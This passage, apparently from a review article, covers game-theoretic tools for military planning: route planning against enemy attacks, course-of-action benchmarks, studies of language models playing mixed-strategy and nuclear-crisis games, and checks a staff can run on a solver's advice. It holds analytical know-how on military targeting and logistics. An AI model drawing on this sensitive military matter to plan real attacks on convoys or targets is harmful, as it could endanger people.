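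Li and colleagues note that a correlated equilibrium can be computed efficiently from a table of payoffs even when a Nash equilibrium cannot. However, it needs a neutral coordinator, which allies might accept but enemies usually would not.

Even an exact equilibrium protects Blue less in these games. Chicken has several equilibria, and separate runs of self-play could reach different ones. If each staff followed its own program's answer, the ships could still clash. The technical obstacle Dalkey described has therefore shrunk much more than the conceptual one.

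### Supply routes under attack

*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) presents a zero-sum model, developed with the U.S. Office of Naval Research, for routing vehicles that an enemy may attack on the road. Blue picks a route, and Red picks road segments to attack within a budget. Attacks near the start or the destination use more of Red's budget. An attack stops the vehicle 50% of the time on a bridge or elevated road and 20% of the time elsewhere.

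Both sides have far too many options to list, but the double oracle method suits the problem because each side's best response is a standard optimisation problem. Blue's is a shortest-path problem, the kind a satellite navigation system solves. Red's is a knapsack problem, in which Red chooses the most valuable set of items that fits its budget. With Red's budget at its highest, the method took under three seconds on a road network in eastern Ukraine. It took 84 seconds on a network in southern California with nearly 159,000 road segments.

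The table shows the chance that the vehicle gets through against Red's highest budget.

| Journey | Fastest route | Single route chosen with Red in mind | Random choice of routes from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad, California | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, California | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York, Ukraine | 8% | 20% | 71% |

The comparison favours the game's solution, because in the first two columns Red knows exactly where the vehicle will be, while in the third it knows only the odds. Much of the improvement may come from unpredictability alone. A random choice among a few sensible routes would have been a better baseline, because it would show how much the equilibrium calculation adds.

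Černý and colleagues also tested what happens when Blue misjudges Red's budget. These are some of the results for the journey from Miramar to Carlsbad.

| Budget Blue planned for | True budget 1 | True budget 3 | True budget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 55% | 38% |
| 3 | 83% | 85% | 72% |
| 6 | 86% | 57% | 70% |

Planning for the strongest Red is risky here because that plan does badly against a budget of 3. The plan for 3 never falls below 72%. It does slightly better than the plan for 6 when the true budget is 6, probably because the program minimises a weighted sum of travel cost and attack penalties instead of maximising the chance of getting through. A staff that cares mainly about the vehicle's survival should ask for a program that maximises it.

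In a test case from *Contested Logistics* (2024), an earlier model of truck deliveries, Red can cut the trucks off completely once its budget reaches four. No schedule helps Blue then, so it needs another road or more protection.

### Testing plans against more replies

Other projects search for strong enemy replies without computing an equilibrium. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) keeps Blue's plan fixed in 50 invented scenarios and lets Red choose from randomly generated plans. Blue wins 92% of simplified wargames when Red uses a single random plan, and 82% when Red uses the best of eight. A staff that tests its plan against only one enemy plan will therefore tend to overrate its own.

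Their benchmark contains very little game theory, however. Blue's advantage is the difference between two quality scores, calculated separately for each side's plan. Each side's best choice is therefore its highest-scoring plan, whatever the other side does, so neither needs to anticipate the other's choice. The benchmark also reports a "Nash gap", which Vidra and colleagues say is not evidence of convergence to an equilibrium.

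*IFPV* (2026) combines several language models to write operational plans, then tests the plans in an adversarial simulation. Mission success was 19.4% higher than when a language model wrote the plan in one step. The baseline was another program, so the result does not show how the plans compare with those written by military staff or how far they are from an equilibrium.

### Language models as planners and opponents

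Only some studies of language models in conflict test whether the models play an equilibrium. The most direct test, *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), gave six models a game with the same structure as the two-base problem. In equilibrium, a player whose prize for one option is raised should still choose that option 50% of the time, and only the opponent's probabilities should change. With the largest prize, the models chose that option at least 95% of the time, and people in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time.

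Many of the replies Foster read gave the correct odds, then a reason to pick one option outright. *Failure to Mix* (2025) also found models that worked out the right mixture but did not follow it. When Foster gave the models a random number generator and told them which odds to use, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. When they chose their own odds, some seldom used the generator, and an opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. A staff should therefore calculate the odds with a solver and make the draw with a separate device.

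Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, measured success in a tournament instead. More than 200 people and several language models each divided 100 units among nine equal battlefields. When the two groups played together, people took the top ten places. The winning entry was (4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13). An opponent who knew this entry could win eight of the nine battlefields with only 87 units, by giving up one of the 21s and sending one more unit than the entry did to each of the others. Every fixed entry has this weakness, so the ranking doesn't measure how close anyone was to an equilibrium mixture.

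Studies of crises mostly measure whether behaviour looks plausible. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. War broke out in 65% of games between two models, 81% with three, 42.5% when two models could exchange messages, and 100% when two models knew the game had ten periods. These changes are in the direction theory predicts. The standard equilibrium with a known end is to attack in the first period, but the models kept the peace for 1.7 periods on average. Chupilkin warns against treating the results as predictions about states.

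In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three AI models led opposing nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. None ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. A staff that used either as its simulated Red would face a very different enemy after a small change to the scenario. Such models may still suggest enemy moves that nobody had listed, but the staff should not use the frequency of those moves as a forecast.

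Language models can also help with work that comes before any game. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote 1,257 requirements for ten invented crises, and the best model got 62% of them right. Across the main group of models, the pass rate for points the briefs should contain was 58% when a document stated the answer but only 33% when the model had to infer it. The models were especially weak at identifying the decisions a commander would face later, so a game table based on their analysis could be missing options. The study did not include briefs written by people, so it cannot show whether a staff would do better.

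### What should come with a recommendation

A staff that receives only "cover A 57% of the time" cannot check the advice or explain it to a commander. It also needs the payoffs, Red's best response, the loss from deviating, and the range of assumptions under which the advice holds. The five-target example is small enough to show all four.

The payoffs are 10, 6, 5, 3 and 2. To find Red's best response, an officer multiplies each target's payoff by the chance that it has no cover. A, B and the depot each give Red 4.29, while the radar gives 3 and the bridge 2. This takes a minute by hand and confirms Blue's guarantee without relying on the software.

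How much Blue loses when the commander deviates from the schedule depends on whether Red notices. If the commander drops the depot and goes back to covering A 62.5% of the time and B the rest, Blue can lose 5, which is 0.71 more than under the schedule. If the commander always covers A, Blue can lose 6.

To test the payoffs, the staff can suppose that it has undervalued one target by 2 and that Red knows the true value.

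| True value | Blue's loss with the recommended odds | Blue's loss with the right odds |
|---|---|---|
| A is worth 12 | 5.14 | 4.44 |
| B is worth 8 | 5.71 | 4.71 |
| The depot is worth 7 | 6.00 | 4.88 |
| The radar is worth 5 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| The bridge is worth 4 | 4.29 | 4.29 |

The depot's value is the most important to check, because Blue leaves the depot uncovered 86% of the time. The staff can ignore the bridge unless someone thinks it is worth more than 4.29. In a larger game, the staff would need software to produce this table, but the table would be no harder to read.

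### Evidence from real staffs

None of these computational studies compares staffs that used a game solver with staffs that did not. Černý and colleagues evaluate their routes in the same model they used to choose them. Testing the routes against Red players who did not help build the model would give better evidence. The closest evidence from practice is older. Planners in war games switched to JOINT DEFENDER, and patrols in Boston became harder to predict under PROTECT, but neither result shows that the defence stopped more attacks.

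Armed forces are adopting decision software anyway. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System was fully operational, and that about 550 people have used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. These facts show that headquarters are using the system, but they don't show that it has improved decisions. The article does not describe Maven as a tool for solving games.

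A trial would have to be fairly large to detect a realistic benefit. If a route planner raised the share of convoys getting through from 50% to 60%, researchers would need almost 400 independent convoys in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Exercises could supply that many if each staff planned several convoys, but convoys planned by the same staff are not fully independent, so the trial would need more. Researchers would also need to record how often commanders overruled the draw, since a planner that works only when commanders follow it may be of little use.
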